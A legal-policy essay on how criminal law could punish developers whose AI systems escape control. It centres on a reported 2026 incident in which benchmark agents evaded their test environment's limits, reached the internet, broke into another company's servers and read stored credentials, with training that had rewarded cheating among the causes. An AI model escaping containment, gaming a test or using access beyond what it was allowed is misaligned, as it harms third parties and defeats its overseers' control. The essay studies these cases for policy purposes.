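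Federal courts might reach the same result. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a man barred by law from having a gun was guilty only if he knew both that he had the gun and that he belonged to the barred group.

*Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) describes how the law developed from requiring one guilty mind for the whole crime to requiring several, one for each part. This is fairer but makes statutes harder to write. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviewed 25 states whose laws follow the Code and found that its rule about a mental element stated only once had caused problems in court. Legislators would do better to specify a mental element for each fact, for example:

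> A person commits an offence if the person knowingly releases an AI system that is uncontrollable, and knows that it is uncontrollable or is reckless as to whether it is.

This wording would cover the activist, the founder and, unless the risk was justified, the chief executive. It leaves out the term "AGI" because a defendant could otherwise argue that they didn't know the model qualified as AGI. If legislators want to limit the crime to AGI, it should be enough that the defendant knew what the model could do.

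Drafters should also avoid the word "willfully". Just Security, an online law journal, explains that "knowingly" normally means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, whereas "willfully" can also require knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Under a "willfully" standard, an executive who had misread the statute might go free.

The penalties should also differ. The activist and the founder could face the highest maximum, while a reckless executive could face a lower one. The Code would place the executive in the lower grade even though the release was deliberate, because the grade depends on the least blameworthy mental state the prosecutor proves for any part of the crime. An executive who never considered whether anyone could control the model would be at most negligent, and so not guilty under this wording.

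## Should unintentional release be a crime?

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents worked together to get around the limits of a test environment, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. A crime that requires knowledge or recklessness might not apply to anyone involved in such an escape, even though dangerous systems may be most likely to escape by accident.

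### A hacking test that went wrong

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. In the test, an agent must find and exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that the company did not plan to release.

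Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for answers elsewhere, getting onto the internet on 8 July and breaking into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for material about the test. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading program required more, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

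The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

Hugging Face caught the intruders without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an attack by an autonomous AI system and no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July. It stopped the tests, quarantined the research model's weights and delayed other training. People therefore regained control fairly quickly once they knew they had lost it.

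*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had also entered the systems of other organisations. There were three, and two had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left some test environments connected.

### Police reports and European inquiries

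Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learned who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malice matters for sentencing, but it doesn't rule out a crime, since many criminal laws don't require malice.

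In Europe, regulators took the lead. On 7 September, the European Commission said it was looking into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). In October, the Commission's AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it thought the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

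By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations that month and eventually impose fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The fines would be administrative, so nobody would get a criminal record.

The Commission may not have even this power. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model that caused most of the damage. A statute that criminalizes release should not include a similar exemption, or should at least make it conditional on safe testing, because the escapes of 2026 happened during tests.

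### American hacking law and the Morris worm

If a human employee had done what the agents did, prosecutors would probably have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), the main American law against hacking. The legal news site Above the Law calls the Act "infamously broad", but its main hacking offences require the defendant to have *intentionally* accessed a computer without permission, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off other people's computers.

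The best-known case about a program that spread beyond its author's control is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under an earlier version of the Act. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security and meant the program to spread widely without slowing computers down.

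The program normally skipped a computer that already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake a copy to keep it out, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the program would return to the same machine. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the problem cost some of them more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

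Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage. The court held that "intentionally" in the statute applied to the access and not to the damage. The Model Penal Code might have helped him, because it generally applies a mental element stated only once to every material element of the offense. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

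Congress has since graded the offence by the offender's attitude to the damage. A person who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly damages it can face up to five years in prison. If the person was not at fault for the damage, the break-in must still be intentional, and the maximum for a first offence is one year.

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think that OpenAI could be at risk under the offence of reckless damage. They suggest that a company may be reckless if it runs a powerful hacking model with its safeguards disabled and some connection to the outside world. They may be right about recklessness, but the offence also requires intentional access. They rely on the Morris case and on a lawsuit over a remote software update by Porsche that caused unintended damage to a car's system. Morris and Porsche both deliberately accessed somebody else's computer, which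 OpenAI did not do.

A court could avoid this problem by treating the agents' intentions as the company's. One agent had noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which would be very damaging evidence if an employee had written it. American courts often hold companies responsible for crimes that employees commit at work, but no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

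Congress also seems to have deliberately excluded careless access. In 1986 it changed the mental element for one of the Act's offences from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and a Senate committee explained that the law should not cover "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A judge who used the Act to punish OpenAI for carelessness would have to disregard that explanation. Under an executive order of June 2026, the Attorney General is to give priority to hacking cases that involve AI, but a president cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

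### The British law on serious computer damage

Britain has an offence that looks better suited to dangerous AI. In 2015, Parliament added section 3ZA to the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* because the government thought the existing ten-year maximum was too low for attacks on things like power grids. The section covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage to human welfare, the economy, the environment or national security, or create a significant risk of it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act threatens lives or national security.

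A defendant can be guilty if they were only reckless about the damage, and nobody has to suffer harm. The section also covers a person who *causes* an unauthorised act, which might include setting an AI agent to work. But the defendant must know at the time that the act is unauthorised. If the July escape had happened in Britain, prosecutors would have had to show that somebody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while the agents were carrying it out. They would also have struggled to show a significant risk of serious damage on a national scale.

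The requirement of knowledge means that section 3ZA could treat two equally dangerous, deliberate releases of the same weights differently. An employee who leaks a model from the company's computers without permission, knowing that it might shut down hospitals, could face life in prison. If the chief executive publishes the same model with the same awareness of the danger, the company has authorised the publication, so section 3ZA would probably apply only if the executive knew that the model would go on to break into other people's computers.

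*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, also finds no apparent intent to secure unauthorised access, which the Act's basic hacking offence requires. The firm sees a potential gap in the law and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be a crime.

### The case for punishing negligence

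A negligence offence would fill that gap. Developers decide which safeguards to switch off and can see what their agents are doing, while a victim like Hugging Face has no say in the test. If the law punished only people who recognised a danger, a manager would also have a reason not to look for one. Parliament has already made it a crime to kill someone by careless driving, and Germany and Switzerland criminalise negligence involving nuclear energy.

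Some philosophers object that a negligent person has not chosen to do wrong, so there is nothing to blame them for. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, replied that it can be fair to punish people for failing to think if they had the ability and a fair opportunity to take the precautions a reasonable person would have taken. His argument applies quite well to a laboratory with a security department, but less well to a student who downloads a model and has no way to test it.

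Whether OpenAI was negligent would depend largely on the warnings it had. According to the company's technical report, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. It shut the system down, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing two days later. The agents reached the internet again the next day through a flaw that nobody had known about.

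The defence would argue that the company could not have fixed a flaw it did not know about. A prosecutor would answer that the company only had to foresee that the agents would try again, not how they would succeed. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that it could have responded more quickly to some of the early signs.

*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* goes further and argues that OpenAI should have seen the escape coming. A paper published in May, co-written by an OpenAI employee, had shown that agents taking the ExploitGym test often succeeded by attacking something other than the weakness they were assigned. One model captured 210 of the hidden answers, but 90 did not count because it had not used the assigned weakness. This is good evidence that agents would ignore the intended route to an answer, but weaker evidence that they would leave the test environment and attack another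 company.

### How much care is enough?

Lawyers sometimes express negligence as a formula. A person is negligent if

P × L > B

where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of taking a precaution that would prevent it. Suppose pausing a test for a week would cost $1 million and remove a 5 per cent chance of a break-in. The company should pause if the break-in would cost more than $1 million ÷ 0.05 = $20 million.

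*The AI Criminal Mastermind* uses a test that weighs an AI's risks against its expected benefits, and warns that developers might excuse large risks by promising to cure cancer. That excuse is much weaker if the test instead weighs the risks against the burden of taking a precaution, because a week's pause would delay the cure by only a week.

The formula is less helpful for the worst risks. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so nearly any precaution would be worth its cost. A jury that applied the formula literally could convict almost any developer of a powerful model, however careful. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a gross departure from proper standards, as the Model Penal Code does, but someone would still have to define those standards.

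### When no single person made the mistake

In their work on punishing AI, Abbott and Sarch call an AI crime "irreducible" if nobody can trace it to a particular person's wrongdoing. The July escape comes close. OpenAI blamed a combination of causes, including training that had rewarded some forms of cheating and agents that picked up goals from one another. Different employees also saw different warnings. The leaders who responded to the takeover on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had noticed some of the communication in May.

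A prosecutor who had to charge individuals might choose the staff on call on 27 June, because the records show they saw an alarm and let the test continue. But those staff might not have designed the test, disabled the safeguards or known what the other team had seen. Convicting them would make them scapegoats for decisions many people made over several months, and the company might change very little.

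This is a good argument against relying on individual negligence, but it does not show that nobody was at fault. A company can be careless because it has no reliable way to pass warnings between teams. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* recommends "systems intentionality", an idea from Australian law under which a court infers a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. A company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could be reckless even if none of its employees was.

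Calling the company reckless may be misleading, because recklessness normally means that somebody was aware of the risk. It would be simpler to call it negligent. Either way, the prosecutor could use the combined knowledge of the company's teams without having to find one guilty engineer.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the prosecutor would not have to prove carelessness, which would spare courts a long argument between experts about what a reasonable developer would have done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability for systemic risks, arguing that such harm is serious enough to count as a wrong against the state and that strict liability would make developers more vigilant. The July escape would probably not qualify as a systemic risk, because the damage was limited and people regained control.

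The paper's comparison with chemicals in a river resembles a real English case, *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972). A manufacturer had installed pumps to stop dirty water from overflowing into a river, but leaves and brambles blocked them. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction although nobody had proved that it was negligent. That result is easier to accept because the penalty was a small fine rather than prison.

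*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also compares people who let AI agents loose with the keepers of dangerous animals. The law it cites, the Animals Act 1971, only makes keepers pay for damage. English criminal law on dogs is a closer match and much harsher. The owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control commits a crime even if the dog has always behaved well, and can go to prison for up to 14 years if the dog kills someone.

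Even this law has a limit. During a raid in London, police officers broke down a man's front door, and his dog ran into the street and bit several of them. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2013 because an owner is guilty only if something he did or failed to do contributed to the situation, even if he was not at fault. Under an AI law with the same limit, a developer would not be guilty if burglars stole a well-guarded model and released it, but could still be guilty if its own agents escaped through a flaw that nobody could have discovered.

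Prison is hard to defend as a penalty when the developer may have done everything the public could ask. People would learn nothing from the conviction about how to behave better. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* acknowledges that researchers have studied attacks that trick AI systems for over twenty years without finding a complete solution.

Strict liability would also give companies a reason to do less testing. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out what safeguards its models needed, and a company that feared a conviction after any escape might prefer not to run such tests. The same deterrent might be an advantage if it discouraged a reckless commercial launch.

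### Compliance as a defence

Canada's Supreme Court found a compromise between negligence and strict liability in 1978. The city of Sault Ste. Marie had hired a contractor to get rid of its rubbish, and the rubbish polluted nearby water. The court held that in such cases the prosecutor needs to prove only the pollution, but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. In 1985, the court ruled that legislators could not make an offence punishable by prison if it allowed no such defence.

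Slabe's proposed offence, which makes the company prove that it took reasonable precautions, works similarly. But a jury could then convict even if it was unsure whether the company had been careless. A heavy fine may be acceptable on that basis, but a long prison sentence for an engineer would be much harder to justify.

Following accepted practice could also be a defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites English negligence law, under which professionals are not negligent if they do what a responsible body of their colleagues considers proper and the practice withstands logical scrutiny. AI companies would welcome this rule, but the group whose practice set the standard would be very small. Axios reports that Meta's models, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, hacked real systems during tests. If common practice were the standard, each company could have cited the other two in its defence.

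Cohen and colleagues advise companies that plan a test with reduced safeguards to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision. They think this record could be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Keeping it would at least force somebody to consider the danger beforehand. But a company can thoroughly document a containment system that doesn't work, so the court should also ask whether anyone had tested the system.

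A safety standard written by a regulator would be a better basis for the defence, as long as a company could not rely on the standard after learning it was inadequate. If a company met every rule in June and then saw its agents break out of their limits, it should not be able to continue the same test in July just because the regulator had not updated the rules.

### Punishing the breach instead of the escape

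Legislators could also make it a crime to break the safety standard, whether or not anything escapes. British workplace law already works like this. After the Science Museum in London failed to maintain a cooling system properly, inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the water. The museum argued that nobody had proved the bacteria got into the air outside. In 1993, the Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a possible danger was enough. The rule would have helped the prosecutors in Birmingham who could not prove how smallpox got out of the university's laboratory.

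An AI standard might require developers to check that a test environment has no internet connection, stop a test if agents get around its limits, and tell the regulator within a day. The first rule would have covered Anthropic's mistake before any of its models used the connection. The second would have required OpenAI to stop its test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The third would have required a report in late May, although the threat of prosecution might discourage some people from reporting their own mistakes.

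The choice of offence would make a great deal of difference to a case like OpenAI's:

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Would it cover the July escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless damage under the US hacking law | Intentional access without permission, and recklessness about damage | Probably not, because nobody at OpenAI intended the access |
| Section 3ZA in the UK | Knowledge that the act was unauthorised, a significant risk of serious damage, and recklessness about the damage | Probably not |
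| Negligent escape | An escape and a gross lack of care | Possibly, because of the earlier warnings |
| Strict liability for an escape | An escape | Yes |
| Strict liability with a defence of reasonable care | An escape; the company must then prove that it was careful | Yes, unless OpenAI could justify resuming the tests |
| Failing to stop a test after agents break its limits | The company knew what the agents had done and continued | Yes, even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face |

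An offence of breaching a standard treats lucky and unlucky developers alike. If two companies ignore the same alarm and only one loses control of its agents, both have taken the same risk. The prosecutor does not have to explain to a jury why an AI system behaved as it did, and engineers know in advance what the law requires of them.

But many breaches will be harmless, so the penalties should depend on the breach. A fine would be enough for a company that forgot to file a report. Prison would be more appropriate for a manager who knew that agents had got around their limits and ordered the test to continue anyway.

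The standard may also be wrong, because nobody yet knows which precautions would reliably contain an AGI. A regulator could spend years enforcing rules that would not contain the next model, and a developer that had obeyed them all would be innocent even if its system escaped. This is a reason to revise the rules often and to keep a separate offence for developers who rely on an outdated rule to release a system they know is dangerous.

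## Who would be punished, and would the threat of prison deter them?

A prosecutor who can prove that a laboratory broke a safety rule still has to decide whom to charge. Suppose an engineer turns off a monitor because it slows down a test, and a manager approves the test without asking about the monitor. The chief executive has promised investors a launch by June, and the board has approved a budget with too few safety staff. If the system then escapes, all of them contributed, but perhaps none did enough to deserve prison. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls this a "many hands" problem, a term from business ethics.

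Prosecutors may respond by charging whoever was closest to the machine. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) notes that prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who had apparently been looking down. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a machine that usually worked.

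### Making the company answer for its AI

American courts hold a company responsible for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". Having rules against the conduct is no defence. In 1972, an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction for an employee's threats to a supplier, although the employee had been told not to make them.

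Courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew and attributed it to their company. In 1987, an appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who split them between several cheques. It approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. That would help a prosecutor whose evidence is spread across several teams, as at OpenAI. But other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge, and adding up innocent facts does not show that anyone intended a crime.

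An AI agent is not an employee, so *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes companies liable for their employees' conduct, does not apply to what it does. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes treating an algorithm as an employee if a company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's conduct as it is for a human employee's.

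OpenAI ran the agents that escaped in July, could switch them off and wanted the test results, so it would probably meet both conditions. But the control condition is hard to apply to an uncontrollable AGI. Once a system had copied itself to other people's computers, its developer could argue that it no longer controlled, and so no longer employed, the system. A court could get around this argument by asking who controlled the system when the escape began. Published weights are a harder case, because the developer controls none of the copies and may earn nothing from them. Under Diamantis's rule, the natural defendant would be whoever ran the copy that did the damage.

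The prosecutor would also need to prove a guilty state of mind, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct. A lending program that wrongly rejects thousands of minority applicants leaves such a pattern, but a first escape may not. Slabe expects the pattern to be difficult to prove and cites METR on how complex and expensive an investigation would be. The July escape might be an exception, because METR and Redwood Research found that around 700 agents took part in the attack. Diamantis has since set out criteria for any rule that holds companies responsible for their algorithms, and concedes in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) that most available liability models do not meet them.

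Slabe's main objection is that *respondeat superior* ignores the quality of a company's safeguards. A careful laboratory and a careless one would be equally guilty if their agents did the same thing. The offence Slabe proposed in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 therefore lets a company avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. If the company failed to prove this, a court could not only fine it but also order it to withdraw the model, or put it on probation and make it build a compliance programme under supervision.

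Slabe points out that Congress already punishes some failures of this kind. It is a federal crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such failures in 2024. In Britain, it has been a crime since September 2017 for a company to fail to prevent its staff or agents from helping others to evade tax, unless it had reasonable procedures in place. Seven years later, the tax authority had 11 live investigations but had brought no prosecutions, according to RPC's *Financial Crime Time* (2024). Slabe accepts that such offences rarely lead to convictions but hopes they will change how companies behave.

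### Executives who could have stopped it

In the United States, an executive can be guilty of some crimes without taking part in them or knowing about them. The Supreme Court established this in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), when it upheld the conviction of the president of a Buffalo company that had shipped mislabelled drugs. The jury had convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company.

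John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse, and Park relied on his subordinates to deal with them, but the inspectors found signs of rats again when they returned. Park was fined $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

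Under this doctrine, prosecutors would focus on the people with power. After the July escape, they could have investigated the leaders who resumed the tests instead of the staff on call. Executives would also have a reason to check that their orders had worked. But the doctrine developed for minor offences with small penalties. Even the longest sentences under it have been short, such as the three months in jail that an appeals court upheld in 2016 for two egg producers whose eggs had made many people ill. A legislature could reasonably use it for failing to maintain a required containment system. It would be much harder to justify for an offence with the 20-year maximum in S. 5493, because American courts expect proof of fault where the penalties are severe.

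Outside directors and investors seldom have authority over a particular test, so the doctrine would rarely apply to them. They would mostly be punished indirectly, because a large fine reduces the value of the company's shares. British banking law does, however, have an offence for a director who knows about a dangerous plan and keeps quiet.

### The bankers' offence and corporate manslaughter

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people in Britain were angry that senior bankers had escaped punishment. Parliament responded with section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, which took effect in March 2016. Under this section, a senior manager commits a crime by taking or agreeing to a decision that causes a bank to fail, or by not taking steps to prevent such a decision. The manager must have been aware that the decision might cause the failure, and their conduct must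 have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

Legislators could keep most of the bank-failure offence and replace "causes a bank to fail" with "causes a loss of control". The offence would then cover a director who could have objected to a reckless release but said nothing. Regulators decide in advance which jobs count as senior management, so a junior engineer could not become the scapegoat.

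However, the Ministry of Justice's *Financial Institutions* (2024), a written answer to the House of Lords, said that the government's database had recorded no prosecutions under section 36. Few British banks have failed since 2016, so prosecutors have had few opportunities. But critics doubted from the start that the offence would work. City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called it an "unworkable paper tiger" on the day it took effect.

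Black and Kershaw (2013), in *Criminalising Bank Managers*, explained why convictions would be difficult. Several people usually take part in a large firm's decisions, and their responsibilities are often vague. Managers can also make their wishes clear without ordering anyone to break a rule. For example, a chief executive at an AI company could tell everyone that coming second would be a disaster, without mentioning the safety tests.

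Black and Kershaw also warned that punishing bankers for negligence might lead cautious people to refuse senior jobs, leaving banks to be run by people who enjoy taking risks. The same could happen at an AI company, where the public most needs the safety-minded executives to stay. This is a good reason to require proof of recklessness, rather than negligence, before sending an executive to prison.

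Britain's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* punishes the organisation instead. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach. The jury may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged people to ignore safety law. Nobody goes to prison for this offence, but the court can impose a fine and order the organisation to correct the fault.

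Supporters of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 hoped it would make large companies easier to convict. The Crown Prosecution Service brought only 25 charges between 2008 and 2017. By August 2022, there had been fewer than 30 convictions, all of relatively small companies, according to Bevan Brittan's *Fines and prison sentences for health and safety manslaughter offences on the rise* (2022). The law firm explains that failings are much easier to trace to senior management in a small company. The head of a multinational may never have heard of a broken machine in one of its factories.

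One case resembles an AI test with reduced safeguards. A worker died at Deco-Pak, a company that, according to the prosecution, had allowed people to bypass or disable a machine's safety features. The jury convicted the company but acquitted one of the two men on trial and could not agree about the other, the managing director, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. This outcome is typical. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* found that, in a set of 25 cases up to 2017, prosecutors charged individuals with manslaughter in 13, but a director or manager was convicted of it along with the company in only two. Companies often pleaded guilty, probably in part because prosecutors might then drop the charges against individuals. An AI company might likewise plead guilty and pay a fine to keep its executives out of prison.

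Since 29 June 2026, prosecutors have had a simpler way to convict organisations. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, an organisation commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, adds that good compliance procedures are no defence. If Parliament passed ControlAI's bill, a chief executive who recklessly developed a superintelligence would make the company guilty too. But prosecutors must first prove that a senior manager committed the offence, so section 250 would not help if an AI escaped and no senior manager had the required state of mind.

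| Rule | Who is punished | What the prosecutor needs | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* (US) | The company | A crime by an employee at work | An AI is not an employee |
| Diamantis's proposal | The company | Control over the AI, benefit from it and a guilty state of mind | A single escape may show no pattern |
| *Dotterweich* and *Park* (US) | Executives | Authority to prevent the violation | Suited only to modest penalties |
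| Corporate manslaughter (UK) | The organisation | A death and a gross failing that involves senior management | Convictions mostly of small companies |
| Section 36 (UK) | Senior bank managers | Awareness of the risk, very poor conduct and a failed bank | No recorded prosecutions by September 2024 |
| Section 250 (UK) | The organisation | An offence by a senior manager | Does not cover an escape without a guilty manager |
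| Slabe's proposal | The company | Serious harm by its AI; the company must prove its precautions | Applies only after harm |

### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin's reviews of deterrence research offer little support for lengthening sentences to make up for rare convictions. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's 2013 review, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later chapter, *Deterrence*, refines this to the certainty of *apprehension*, meaning that the chance of getting caught matters more than what happens afterwards.

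One of the studies that Nagin reviewed looked at Florida, where courts punish people much more severely once they turn 18. Crime fell by only about 2 per cent at that birthday, not by the large amount expected if severity deterred them. A study of California's "three strikes" law found a larger effect. People with two strikes, who risked at least 25 years in prison for another serious crime, were arrested about a fifth less often than people who had been tried for two such crimes but received only one strike. Severity can therefore deter people, but California had to imprison many people for decades to achieve this.

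These studies are about teenagers and repeat offenders, many of whom act on impulse or do not know the penalty. AI executives make their decisions over months, have lawyers to explain the law and would lose a great deal by going to prison, so a long sentence might worry them more than it worries a burglar. But they may be so sure of their safeguards that they never expect to be prosecuted.

Evidence about companies is more relevant but weaker. In a 2014 systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, Sally Simpson and colleagues examined published and unpublished studies of how new laws, punishments and regulatory measures such as inspections affected offending by companies and their staff. Few of the studies were experiments, so it was often unclear whether an intervention had caused the change that followed it. Punishment alone had no consistent effect. Combinations of measures, such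 as inspections backed by penalties, had the best results.

For AI, this suggests funding inspectors before lengthening prison sentences. It does not prove that prison would be useless, because the studies cover offences such as pollution and fraud, and few executives in any industry have gone to prison.

### When there is no court left

Black and Kershaw list four conditions for a sanction to work. Someone has to detect the offence, the authorities have to think it worth pursuing, the case has to succeed, and the penalty has to matter to the offender. A crime of losing control of AGI has another condition, that there is still a court to hear the case. The threat a developer faces is roughly

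expected sentence = chance of an event that a court can try × chance of detection × chance of a charge × chance of conviction × sentence

Suppose a careless project has a 2 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of control, after which no courts would remain, and a 10 per cent chance of causing an escape that people manage to reverse. Suppose also that the developer is certain to break a safety rule, for example by continuing a test after AI agents have got around their limits. These figures and the others in the table are invented, but they show how much the threat of prison depends on which of these events legislators make a crime.

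| The crime is complete when | Chance of an event a court can try | Detection | Charge | Conviction | Sentence | Expected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People permanently lose control | 0 | – | – | – | Life | 0 |
| A system escapes, but people regain control | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 years | 3 months |
| The developer breaks the safety rule | 100% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 2 years | About 6 months |

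Even a life sentence for causing the catastrophe adds no deterrence. All the deterrence comes from punishing near misses and earlier acts. In this example, a two-year sentence for breaking the rule deters more than a 20-year sentence for the escape, which would have to be more than 38 years to deter as much.

The result depends on how many broken rules the authorities detect. If they detected fewer than about 31 per cent, the 20-year offence would become the greater threat. The rule must also relate to the danger, or developers will learn to fill in forms correctly and otherwise carry on as before.

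The same calculation applies to fines on companies. Suppose launching early is worth $1 billion to a company. If the crime is letting a system escape, the chance of conviction is only 1.25 per cent, so the fine would have to exceed $80 billion to outweigh the gain. If the crime is breaking the rule, the chance is 24 per cent and a fine of about $4.2 billion is enough. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, ControlAI's limit of 10 per cent would allow a fine of $5 billion, which is enough if the crime is breaking the rule but far too little if it is letting a system escape.

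Real executives do not multiply probabilities like this, and an arrest would damage their careers even if a jury acquitted them. But the zero in the table does not depend on the invented figures.

### Reasons to hide the danger

A developer can also reduce the threat of prison without making anything safer. If a company monitors its systems less closely and halves the chance that anyone will detect an escape, the expected sentence for an escape falls from three months to six weeks, while the risk of catastrophe stays the same or grows.

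For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with hacking attacks on companies. They found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its results confidential, and sometimes tell the experts not to write a report. This secrecy protects the company in court but makes it harder for engineers to learn what went wrong. If prison were at stake, lawyers at an AI company would have an even stronger reason to advise against a written report.

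The public knows about several of the 2026 escapes only because companies chose to disclose them. If every intrusion had been a crime, Anthropic might have decided not to review its old tests. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

Making it a crime not to report could produce too many trivial reports. British bank staff can go to prison for failing to report suspected money laundering, and the Law Commission noted in 2019 that this encouraged them to protect themselves by reporting transactions without clear grounds for suspicion. The authorities received 901,000 reports in the year to March 2022. A small AI regulator could miss a serious warning among thousands of trivial ones, so the duty to report should apply to specific events, such as an agent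 reaching the internet without permission.

Some researchers would also hide their work or move it to countries without such a law. A training run that needs a large data centre is difficult to hide, but a small team could easily hide its tests of a new method on rented computers. Fewer outsiders would probably check the hidden work.

### Rewards for reporting

In the United States, the first company to report a price-fixing cartel it belongs to can escape prosecution, and so can its employees if they cooperate. The government made this offer much more reliable in 1993. The economist Nathan Miller later estimated that the change raised the rate of cartel detection by about 60 per cent and reduced the rate at which new cartels formed by a similar amount.

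Part of this success came from fear that another member would confess first. A laboratory that has hidden an escape has no accomplice to fear, so immunity alone would be less attractive. Its employees could create a similar fear if the law protected and rewarded them for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. If an engineer might earn millions by reporting an escape, hiding it would be much riskier for everyone else.

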